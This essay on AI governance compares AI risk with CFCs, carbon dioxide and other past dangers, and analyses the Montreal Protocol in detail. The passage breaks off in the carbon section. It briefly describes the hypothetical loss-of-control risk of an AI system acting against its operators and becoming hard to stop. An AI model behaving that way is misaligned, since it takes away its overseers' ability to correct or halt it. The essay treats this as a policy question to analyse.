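# AI risk compared with CFCs, carbon dioxide, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and cryptography

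## What the comparisons are meant to show

People who argue about how to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from past dangers, including the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, carbon dioxide, nuclear weapons, gene splicing and strong encryption. Each raised a question of restraint, which means not making, using or spreading something dangerous, or doing so more slowly, by choice or by law. The results ranged from a near-complete ban to a near-complete failure of control, so the choice of comparison strongly affects the conclusion. People who have the ozone treaty in mind will expect a treaty on AI to work, while those thinking of carbon dioxide will expect decades of talk.

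Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans. They release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and later amendments required them to phase it out.

Burning coal, oil or gas releases carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet wherever it comes from. Governments have negotiated over it since the early 1990s, and world emissions have risen for most of that time.

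The United States built the first nuclear weapons and dropped two on Japan in 1945, and a plan to put the technology under international control failed soon afterwards. Later treaties and inspections were more successful, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms. Biologists developed the technique in the early 1970s, and it raised fears that new germs might escape from laboratories. Biologists themselves called for a moratorium in 1974, and after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, they went back to work under safety rules.

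Cryptography means scrambling a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Into the 1990s, the US government restricted strong encryption through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send goods, software or knowledge abroad. Encryption software spread despite these controls.

The comparisons concern three dangers from AI. Misuse is people using an AI system for harmful ends. Loss of control is an AI system causing harm by acting against the intentions of those who run it. The third danger is conflict between states that race for an advantage, each building faster and checking less for fear of the other. All three grow with advances in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Two ingredients of frontier AI matter for any attempt to control it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who holds them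 can copy them like any other file. Compute is the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run models. A past case may be relevant to one danger and not the others. The history of encryption, for example, is useful for understanding the misuse of something easily copied, but much less useful for understanding a military race between states.

### Where the list of cases came from

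Most of these comparisons appeared in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, posted no later than 6 June 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, wrote the post to help forecast whether the world's leading decision-makers would cope with human-level AI without the special efforts that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary.

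The post outlined a rough argument for hope, crediting Carl Shulman for its structure. In this argument, leaders tend to act on dangers that give visible warning, and AI will probably give such warning because progress in fields such as vision and speech has mostly been smooth. Leaders will therefore probably take safety measures, and the measures will be enough. The post gave three reasons to take little comfort from this: leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, the chance of AI arriving without visible signals was above 10 per cent, and the measures would likely fall short. To test the argument against history, the post invited readers to suggest past events that resembled AI risk and listed ten candidates: nuclear weapons, climate change, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, CFCs, asteroids, cyberterrorism, the Spanish flu, the 2008 financial crisis and large wars.

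The comparisons were leads for a research project, and nobody had yet checked how well any of them fitted. One commenter added cryptography as an obvious forerunner within computing, and inferred from it that governments would try to delay the development of "weaponizable" technology by others. Another asked whether AI was like CFCs, carbon dioxide or hacking, and argued that banning CFCs cost little and gained much, whereas cutting carbon would cost so much that politicians did nothing. This is a better question than the post's, which was about the quality of leaders, because leaders' good conduct on a cheap problem is weak evidence of how they would act on an expensive one.

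The same author's follow-up on 15 June, *Elites and AI*, provisionally answered "probably not". It collected opinions from optimists and pessimists but warned that the sample represented no particular group. In September, MIRI published *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. Jonah Sinick, who did the research, compared several cases with AGI on six features: the threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time; the world may have very little experience of it; a good outcome may take difficult global coordination; it may also take a lot of careful work in advance; policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem; and failure would be a global disaster.

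By these standards, climate change looked too unlike AI to teach much, largely because its expected damage was far smaller and would fall mostly on poor people in poor countries rather than on policy-makers. CFCs looked worth more study because policy-makers may have solved that global risk surprisingly quickly. MIRI listed nuclear proliferation and recombinant DNA for later study. It was right not to draw confident conclusions from so few cases.

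The six features also have a hole in them. They cover how bad the danger is and how much policy-makers want to escape it, but none of them measures what restraint costs or how easily somebody can get round it. Climate change drops out for having too few victims among the powerful, when the expense of dealing with it may be the most instructive thing about it. (Researchers have gone on making such comparisons since, in reviews by the research organisation RAND and by Hatz among others.)

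### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or a similar one. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that other planets might have inhabitants, because like the Earth they orbit the sun, get light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. With CFCs as the source and AI as the target, the argument is that both threaten the whole world and come from large companies, and governments managed to ban CFCs, so they could ban dangerous AI too.

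Counting the likenesses between two cases doesn't show how strongly the comparison supports a conclusion, because a likeness can be exact and still be irrelevant to that conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, works in both directions, and holds between A and C if it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared logic gives no reason to think that congruent line segments do.

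A similarity can even count against the conclusion it seems to support. Mars and Antarctica are both cold, which makes life less likely, so the microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes are a poor reason to expect microbes on Mars today. They are more likely to have lived there 3.5 billion years ago, when Mars was probably warmer. The destructive power that nuclear weapons share with some imagined forms of AI may be a similarity of this kind. That power frightened governments into proposing international control, but it also gave each of them a reason to want the weapons.

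So the argument needs a link, in the source case, between the shared features and the inferred one. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, held that the link must be causal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, without knowing what connected this property to the other twelve. But Franklin could call for an experiment. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century with a different treaty, so an argument from history has to rely more on a causal explanation than Franklin's did.

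Paul Bartha's version of the requirement has two parts and is more useful for history. There must be a clear connection in the source case between what the cases share and what one hopes to infer, and no known difference in the target case that would break that connection. If governments could ban CFCs because industry had a cheap substitute that gave most of the benefit with less of the danger, then the question for AI is whether it has such a substitute, and the size of the companies doesn't matter. If the ban worked instead because a few firms made most of the gas, the number of AI developers matters a great deal. Most of the work is therefore in finding out why control worked or failed in the old case, before considering AI.

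Surface differences do not in themselves weaken an analogy. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things themselves are similar, so model weights can be compared with refrigerant even though they look nothing alike. Ignorance is a worse problem, because an analogy is weaker the less one knows about either side, and much about future AI is unknown. An analogy may still show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously, even where it cannot supply a probability. With only five cases, that is usually the strongest claim one can defend.

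### When restraint pays

According to the 2013 case for hope, "personal and tribal selfishness" favours reducing AI risk but may not favour action on climate change. A commenter called this obviously false because whoever holds back bears the whole burden of doing so, while the harm from not holding back falls on the entire world, as with carbon. Either could be right, depending on the numbers, and a simple test shows which numbers matter.

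Restraint *pays alone* for a country if

(cut in the probability of harm from its own restraint) × (its loss if the harm happens) > (its cost of restraint)

whatever other countries do. Restraint *pays jointly* if the same inequality holds for the cut in probability that everyone's restraint achieves together, set against the country's own share of the cost. The cost includes every benefit that the country gives up, military advantage among them.

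In this example, which uses invented figures, two countries would each lose 100 billion dollars in a disaster. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent if neither holds back and zero if both do. The table gives each country's expected cost in billions of dollars, which is its expected harm plus what it spends on restraint.

| | Cost of restraint | Chance of disaster if only one holds back | Bill if neither holds back | Bill for the one that holds back alone | Bill for the one that does not | Bill if both hold back |
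|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays alone | 5 | 10% | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 15 | 10% | 20 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Assurance game | 15 | 18% | 20 | 33 | 18 | 15 |

In the top row, each country avoids a loss of 10 and gives up 5 by holding back. It should therefore hold back even if the other never does, and a treaty would change little.

If the cost of holding back rises to 15, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all hold back, but each does better by not holding back. Each country pays 15 if both hold back and 20 if neither does. But if its neighbour holds back, a country can pay 10 instead of 15 by not doing so, and if its neighbour doesn't, holding back alone would raise its bill from 20 to 25. A country that pays 10 is free riding, because it benefits from the other's restraint and bears none of the cost.

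The bottom row has the same cost and the same total danger, but nearly all of the danger remains unless both countries hold back. Holding back alone saves only 2. Once the other country has held back, joining in saves 18 and costs 15. This is an assurance game, where each country prefers to hold back if the others do, and not otherwise. The difficulty is trust, because a country that holds back while the other cheats loses 33, the largest loss in the table. It will therefore want verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Verification alone would not solve the prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by cheating even if they understand each other perfectly, so something has to change the payoffs as well.

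Retaliation can do that. In *Army of None* (2018), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre argues that fear of reprisal in kind deters countries from breaking weapons bans more than any treaty does. In the Second World War, Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, but neither Japan nor Germany used poison gas in battle against enemies who could retaliate with it. In the table's terms, reprisal adds to the free rider's 10, and once it adds more than 5, the dilemma becomes an assurance game. Each side must also be able to tell when the other has broken the ban. Scharre cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that anyone can recognise a rule of "no gas", while a rule of "some gas" leads to arguments over how much and where.

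The people whose opinions *Elites and AI* collected already disagreed about which row AI belongs in. The economist James Miller pictured the American and Chinese militaries choosing whether to build superhuman AI slowly or quickly. If China goes slowly, the United States may accept some extra risk of destroying the world for a much better chance of being first; if China goes quickly, the United States will not want to lose. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint is hard because it means giving up the chance to be first. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, replied to a different pessimist that nobody benefits if AI runs away and kills everyone, which gives all sides a strong incentive to solve the problem together. If a system built hastily would very probably escape control, holding back gives up nothing of value, and the game looks much more like assurance. Robin Hanson, another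 economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely but did not explain why. Miller and Salamon differ largely in how likely they think a fast builder is to end up with a system it can control.

The test ignores differences between a country's interests and those of the people who decide for it. These people may lose far less than the country does, a criticism Sinick makes about climate change, or may profit from going ahead. The test also doesn't account for governments acting on the probabilities they believe, which can be very different from the true ones.

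### Other differences between the cases

Six more features help explain the results, and each affects part of the test.

Substitutes make restraint easier. They matter most for dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, because a ban also takes away the peaceful uses.

The number of producers affects how many parties have to agree and how much of the danger each can remove by itself. Scharre treats the number of countries needed for a ban as a critical factor, and notes that arms control was easier in the Cold War, when there were only two great powers. The producers may also be companies. One study in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection observes that states owned and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private firms do most of the work on AI.

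Traceable inputs make verification possible. The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors have something physical to look for. An input that is scarce and comes from few suppliers is a chokepoint, because others can control the whole activity by controlling access to that input. The obvious candidate for such an input in AI is compute.

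Restraint can fail when a technology is easy to copy. CFCs have to be made in factories, so closing a factory cuts the supply. But once a cipher or a set of model weights gets out, others can copy it, and the original maker's restraint no longer protects anyone.

The more military value a technology has, the more a state loses by holding back while a rival does not. The same study of early nuclear technology argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second strike (the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack), but that no such plateau is in sight for AI. If so, "enough" is harder to define for AI than it was for warheads, and an agreement to stop at some level is harder to write.

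Visible harm changes how likely and how severe people believe a disaster would be. The world saw two cities destroyed before it debated the control of atomic energy, while the accident risks of AI may seem subtle or fantastic until an accident happens. Scharre points out that states often fail to grasp how terrible a weapon is until they see it used in battle, but also that an untried weapon can be easier to ban, because its usefulness is still in doubt and no army depends on it yet.

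## CFCs: how a cheap substitute and trade rules made a ban possible

Governments have come closer to abolishing CFCs than any of the other four dangers. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Montreal Protocol has ended almost 99 per cent of the production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals. Scholars still argue about why the ban worked.

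### From a warning to a phase-out

Chemists developed the first CFCs in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire. The new gases did not burn and were barely toxic, and companies went on to use them to cool cars and houses, blow foam, clean electronics and propel hair spray. Cosmetic and convenience sprays made up about 58 per cent of CFC sales in 1976.

CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them both useful and dangerous. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases last long enough to carry their chlorine up to the ozone layer. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone. Researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier, and one estimate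 was that a 1 per cent loss would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

At this point nobody had observed any damage. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative" (Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007). American shoppers believed it anyway and cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half. In 1977 Congress allowed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health by affecting the ozone layer, a standard that did not require proof of harm. The EPA banned CFCs in non-essential sprays the next year, and American production of such aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent. Canada and a few Nordic countries took similar steps. These changes caused little disruption because pumps and roll-on sticks do the same job as sprays.

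Most other countries did not follow. European governments thought the science was too weak to justify the expense, their voters worried less than Americans did, and industry warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), another big producer. Most European countries adopted only voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of emissions.

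The US government also lost interest after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. In 1982 some members of the American delegation to the ozone talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosol sprays in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. A year later the United States changed course again and asked other countries to copy its ban. It would have benefited at almost no further cost, because it had already paid to replace its own sprays. The Europeans, who would have had to pay, refused.

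In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set a framework for later talks but required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where ozone had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. The discovery made the negotiations more urgent than theory alone had. Serious bargaining began in December 1986. The Americans proposed a 95 per cent cut and the European Community proposed a freeze. In September 1987 delegates from more than sixty countries agreed in Montreal to cut CFCs by 50 per cent by 1998 and, from 1992, to freeze halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. In London in 1990, with the Europeans now in favour, governments agreed to end the production and use of CFCs by 2000.

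### What restraint was worth to the United States

The EPA estimated how much the Montreal cuts would cost and save the United States if it made them alone and if every country made them. The table gives the figures Sunstein reports, in billions of 1985 dollars, along with the ratios calculated from them and the ozone loss expected in each case.

| | No controls | United States cuts alone | Treaty in force |
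|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Benefit for each dollar of cost | – | about 65 | about 170 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these numbers restraint paid alone, and by a huge margin. The United States would have gained $65 for each dollar it spent even if no other country had ever joined in. Sunstein therefore denies that ozone was a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the countries that mattered most. They had no reason to cheat, and several cut their emissions before the treaty required it and by more than it required. (He allows that they may have done so partly because they saw the treaty coming.)

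But the last two rows show that a country can be right to act alone and still fail to solve the problem. If only the United States had made cuts, half the ozone layer would still have been gone by 2100, only slightly later than with no cuts at all. Most of the $1,373 billion must therefore have come from delaying the damage. A treaty would prevent the damage, and other countries' participation was worth another $2,202 billion to the United States. That explains why the American government worked so hard to bring them in, even though it would have gained from acting alone.

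The benefits come mainly from preventing skin cancer deaths and cataracts. The EPA projected that, without controls, the United States would have more than five million skin cancer deaths and over 25 million cases of cataracts by 2165. Halving CFCs would reduce these to about 200,000 and two million. A forecast that covers nearly 180 years is easy to challenge, and Sunstein concedes that the agency may have had an interest in making the treaty look good. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would still have gained more than six dollars for each dollar spent by acting alone.

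The choice of discount rate, the percentage by which economists shrink a future benefit for each year of waiting, matters more. The EPA used a low one. At 2 per cent, $100 of benefit a century away counts as about $14 now, and at 6 per cent it counts as 30 cents, about 47 times less. If all the benefits lay a century ahead, the higher rate would turn a benefit-to-cost ratio of 65 to 1 into less than 1.5 to 1. Many lay nearer than that, so the real effect would have been smaller, but the American case for restraint still depended on caring about Americans not yet born.

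Later estimates changed the figures but not the conclusion. Willi and colleagues cite a newer EPA model in which the fully implemented treaty prevents about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths in the United States, far fewer than the first estimate, and yields health benefits of about $4.2 trillion. Sunstein's rough global estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, puts benefits at $1,131 billion between 1987 and 2060 and costs at $235 billion, a ratio of about 5 to 1. The shorter period must explain some of the gap between this ratio and the American ones. Another reason is that skin cancer from ultraviolet light mostly threatens people with light skin, so many countries had less to gain than the United States. For much of the poorer world, cutting CFC use unilaterally did not appear to be worth the cost.

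### How the treaty stopped leakage

A ban that covers only some countries encourages leakage, in which the banned activity moves to countries without the ban. CFCs were simple to make, so a producer could have closed a plant in a member country, opened one outside the treaty, and sold the gas back to its old customers. The Montreal Protocol countered this with several provisions that depended on one another.

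The scheduled cuts applied to consumption as well as production. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government could not meet its target by closing its own factories and buying from abroad. Fixed dates gave companies time to plan. Members met regularly to tighten the schedule as the science improved, and within three years they had replaced the planned 50 per cent cut with a phase-out.

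Members also agreed not to trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, or to buy products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could therefore sell CFCs and these products only at home and to other outsiders. This penalty would have been small if the treaty had few members, but once the United States and Western Europe had joined, an outsider had few countries left to trade these goods with. Each country that joined increased the trade that the rest lost by staying out, which moved the remaining countries from a prisoner's dilemma towards an assurance game.

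The trade rules were harder to enforce for goods made with CFCs that no longer contained them. A customs officer can find the CFCs in a refrigerator, but not in a circuit board that a factory has cleaned with a CFC solvent. The treaty provided for a possible ban on such goods, but checking them would have meant inspecting foreign factories.

Poorer countries needed more than a threat to persuade them to join the treaty. They used few CFCs, but their demand for refrigeration was growing. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 per cent of the CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries a ten-year grace period, during which they could raise their consumption to a set limit, and then required them to halve it over the next ten years. A fund, whose initial resources Sunstein puts at $400 million, helped pay for their switch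 away from CFCs. Even if the United States had paid the full amount, it would have added only about 2 per cent to the $21 billion that the EPA expected the country to spend on its own cuts.

Without the grace period, the biggest future producers might have stayed outside the treaty and traded with each other, and the trade rules would then have split the market in two. So the rich countries accepted some extra CFCs for a decade in return for a single set of rules that eventually covered every country.

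### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1986, after twelve years of fighting controls, DuPont endorsed an international freeze on CFC emissions. It and other American producers later promised to stop making the gases. Sunstein admits the reasons remain unclear, though the commercial ones are fairly easy to reconstruct.

A company will support a ban on its own product if it expects to earn more from the replacement under the ban than from the product without it. CFCs were one of DuPont's many product lines and not especially profitable, so it had little to lose. The 1978 aerosol ban had already taken away much of the American market and pushed the company to look for alternatives, and by 1986 that research was going well. The replacements were harder to make, which gave DuPont an advantage over foreign competitors. European officials suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes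 and wanted a treaty to create customers for them. Fear for its reputation after the discovery of the ozone hole probably also made DuPont more willing to support a ban.

DuPont could profit from a costlier replacement only if nobody could undercut it with cheap CFCs. It warned that as many countries as possible had to join a phase-out, or other manufacturers would move production to those that had not signed. The company and the treaty's supporters therefore wanted the same trade rules, for different reasons. ICI later made a similar calculation, and British opposition faded.

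### Whether the sums or the substitutes decided it

Sunstein argues more broadly that cost-benefit analysis (totalling a policy's gains and losses in money) drove American policy. In 1987 the White House budget office was sceptical of deep cuts in CFCs, while the EPA favoured them. Then the president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that the deaths avoided were worth far more than the controls would cost, even by industry's own estimate. A senior participant later called the study "a major break".

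Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, calls this an imaginary precedent. In his account, a coalition of scientists and officials from the EPA, NASA, the State Department and the United Nations got the treaty passed despite long resistance from Reagan's White House, and several accidents helped them. American producers wanted their European rivals to face the same rules. The European Community stopped resisting after the Greens first won seats in the German parliament, and the other members outmanoeuvred Britain. The two men draw on the same book, *Ozone Diplomacy* by the American negotiator Richard Benedick, so they disagree mainly about which events mattered.

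The dates support Grundmann on how the policy began. Congress and the EPA acted in 1977 and 1978, and Willi and colleagues know of no credible cost-benefit analysis of a phase-out done in that decade, since nobody could price replacements that did not yet exist. The council's study also came after DuPont changed its position. The study can explain how a divided administration settled its argument in the last months before Montreal, which is a real role but a smaller one than Sunstein gives it.

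For the comparison with AI, whether officials calculated the costs and benefits of restricting CFCs matters less than whether the calculation would have favored restriction. Grundmann's coalition had an easier job because its opponents could not point to any great loss. But his account also contains a warning, because restriction still took thirteen years from the first scientific paper and needed people inside government who were willing to fight for it, even though the benefits to a country acting alone were many times the costs.

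The disagreement about substitutes is more important. Sunstein links industry's shift in 1986 to progress on substitutes, which would make them a cause of the treaty. Grundmann has them arriving quickly once governments had agreed. The evidence that Willi and colleagues collect suggests that the order varied from one use to another:

- Alternatives to CFCs in spray cans existed in the mid-1970s and had replaced them across North America by 1978.
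- A milder relative of the CFCs, HCFC-22, was already in production in the 1970s and could have taken over some refrigeration.
- Chemists developed and tested HFC-134a, which can replace the common refrigerant CFC-12, in the 1970s. No company made it commercially until after the treaty.
- In January 1988, four months after Montreal, Bell Laboratories and AT&T announced a cleaning fluid made from plant oils that could replace half of one CFC solvent within a year.
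- In December 1989 German manufacturers announced a way to halve the CFC-12 in insulating foam.

Most of the chemistry was known before the treaty, but many of the products came after it, when companies had a reason to build factories for substitutes they had set aside. Having a substitute available did not lead them to cut back on CFCs until a law or a frightened public demanded it. Willi and colleagues also model what would have happened if governments had ordered the feasible changes from 1975 onwards, including a 97 per cent cut in CFCs for sprays. They find that the ozone hole would have been smaller and would have recovered earlier.

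Two other ozone-destroying chemicals provide a rough check on this explanation. Methyl bromide, a poison that farmers use to sterilise soil, came under the same treaty and trade rules. American growers insisted that they could not do without it and won exemptions for cases of "significant market disruption", which delayed its phase-out by years. The treaty does not control nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, and there is no simple replacement for the practices that release it. This suggests that good treaty design was not enough by itself. The Montreal Protocol worked fastest where users could switch cheaply and had no strong lobby.

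### The ozone layer now, and the gases that replaced CFCs

The treaty's latest complete scientific assessment was published in 2022. According to a summary by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

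The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be a misleading guide to recovery. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic hole was one of the weakest in over two decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the size of the 2026 hole to unusual weather and still expects recovery later this century. The 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

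An exemption in the treaty is causing a more lasting problem. Companies may still make ozone-destroying chemicals as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's account of their results, *Repair delayed* (2026), this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, about 3.6 per cent now escapes, and the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years later as a result.

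The substitutes were also harmful. The first, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still contain chlorine, but mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. A tonne of HCFC-22 does about 3 per cent of the ozone damage of a tonne of CFC-11. Over a century, it also warms the planet 1,780 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with 10,300 times for CFC-12. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which came next, contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases too.

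Governments dealt with this by extending the treaty through the Kigali Amendment of 2016, agreeing to cut the use of HFCs by 80 per cent by 2047. This could avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The fund for poorer countries has a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

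Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air, because gas from even a hidden factory mixes into the atmosphere. In the 2010s they noticed that some banned gases were no longer declining as expected, and much of the excess was gone by 2020. They now find a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the amount in the atmosphere.

### Is there a substitute for dangerous AI?

Only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train frontier AI. A first agreement would therefore involve few parties, as it did with CFCs, which looks promising. It is harder to say what those companies would sell in place of frontier AI.

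With CFCs, the useful property could be separated from the harmful one. Chemists could look among close relatives of CFCs for molecules that cooled or sprayed well without putting chlorine in the stratosphere. With AI, the two are much harder to separate. Customers will pay most for a system that can finish a long, unfamiliar job without supervision, and the same ability would make a system hard to stop if it acted against its operators' intentions.

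Narrow AI systems are one possible substitute for general ones. A program that only predicts protein shapes or only reads X-rays has no general ability to plan, and such programs could provide much of what people hope for from AI in medicine and industry. Relying on them would considerably reduce the danger of loss of control. It would do less to prevent misuse, because a program that only designs proteins may also be able to design a toxin. Users would also lose the convenience of having one system for thousands of tasks, which is a large part of what they now pay for. Companies would have a strong incentive to describe fairly general systems as narrow, and the boundary is hard to define because regulators have no measure comparable to the ozone-depletion figure for HCFC-22.

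The other candidate is a general system that is safer by design. Developers could leave the details of dangerous biology out of the training data, or build a system that only answers questions and takes no actions. The first option is probably the closest AI equivalent of the early CFC replacements. Few customers need help with pathogens, so the safer version would keep nearly all of its value, as spray cans did without CFCs. A system that only answers questions loses more value because people still have to do the work. It also may not stay safe, because a user can connect it to software that carries out its answers and prompts it for the next step.

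In a race between states, there may be no substitute for powerful AI. A government that wants AI to outdo a rival wants the same power the rival fears, so a safer system with less of that power would not serve its purpose.

AI companies may not want a substitute even where one is possible. CFCs were a minor product for DuPont and ICI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing but AI. Google and Microsoft have other large businesses, though they are rebuilding many of those around AI. A company whose survival depends on a product will fight a ban on it far harder than DuPont did, and this is the best reason to doubt that the AI industry will follow DuPont in eventually supporting one.

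The objection is stronger against a ban than against a compulsory switch to a safer product. DuPont stayed in the refrigerant business by selling a different refrigerant. An AI company that could offer a demonstrably safer system with, say, 95 per cent of the usefulness would keep most of its revenue, and it might also win customers from competitors if the law barred their riskier systems. It would support such a law more strongly because its whole business is in AI. For the same reason, it would strongly oppose the law if the safer system were only half as useful. The company's position therefore depends largely on how much usefulness the safer system gives up, and nobody can measure that today because there is no agreed way to show that one advanced system is safer than another.

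The history of CFCs gives a reason not to wait for industry to close the gap on its own. DuPont looked for alternatives partly because the 1978 ban had already hurt its market, and several substitutes came to market only after the treaty had guaranteed demand for them. Rules that require evidence of safety before release could do something similar for AI. The gamble would be greater than it was in 1987, when governments had good grounds to think that substitutes existed because chemists had already made some.

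The trade rules would be easier to copy than the substitute, at least in part. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders or to buy AI services from them. Chips are physical goods from few suppliers, so staying out would hurt a country that depended on imports. But a drug or software designed with a forbidden model, like a circuit board cleaned with CFCs, carries no trace of how it was made. Model weights can cross a border without passing through customs, and a secret training run releases nothing into the air that outsiders could sample. Losing export customers was a serious penalty for a country that made refrigerators, but it would matter much less to a government that wanted AI for its own army and could make or smuggle the chips.

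## Carbon dioxide: why large costs and free riding slowed agreement

Governments began to negotiate over carbon dioxide (CO2) soon after they signed the Montreal Protocol, and many people saw the ozone treaty as a model. The two problems look alike because CFCs and CO2 both stay in the air for a long time and do harm far from where people release them, and no country can stop the harm alone. But CFCs were useful in a few products, while nearly all activity in a modern economy released CO2.

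### A gas from the whole energy system

In the 1990s coal, oil and gas supplied most of the world's electricity and almost all its transport. Chemists could swap one refrigerant for another, but nobody had a comparable replacement for fossil fuel. Solar power cost several times as much as coal power, batteries were too heavy and expensive for an ordinary car, and voters in many countries did not want more nuclear plants. Equipment that burns fuel also lasts a long time. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Barrett (2008) puts the life of a coal plant at 40 or 50 years, so one that opened in 1997 could still be running in the 2040s.

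A modest cut in emissions would not solve the problem. The oceans absorb some of the CO2 that people emit, but only until air and sea are in balance. The amount in the air can therefore stabilize, at any level, only if net emissions eventually fall to zero.

The harm also comes long after the benefit of burning the fuel, and much of it falls on other people. Sunstein reproduces estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer of what 2.5 °C of warming would cost. India would lose 4.93 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP), Africa 3.91 per cent and Western Europe 2.83 per cent. The United States would lose only 0.45 per cent and China 0.22 per cent, while Russia would gain 0.65 per cent, mainly because its farms would do better. The United States and China produced about 35 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2000, so on these figures the countries with the most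 power to limit warming stood to lose fairly little from it. These differences may also be one reason why Europe, which had been slow to act on CFCs, was keener than the United States to act on carbon.

These estimates describe gradual warming. Daniel Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, objects that a sudden shift in ocean currents would hurt every country so badly that it would be pointless to talk of winners and losers. Nordhaus and Boyer's figures partly support him, since they expected a climate catastrophe to cost China and the United States about 22 per cent of GDP each.

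Magraw, an environmental lawyer who worked in the US government for most of the 1990s, adds that scientists were much less sure about warming than about ozone. They did not know how much heat clouds would trap or reflect, how much carbon the oceans could hold, or what would happen in any particular region. Politicians who wanted to wait could always cite an unanswered scientific question as a reason.

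### From Toronto to Kyoto

In 1988 a conference in Toronto proposed that the world cut its CO2 emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. By 2004 emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Nobody in particular was responsible for meeting the worldwide target, and the four countries that adopted it for themselves (Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg) all missed it.

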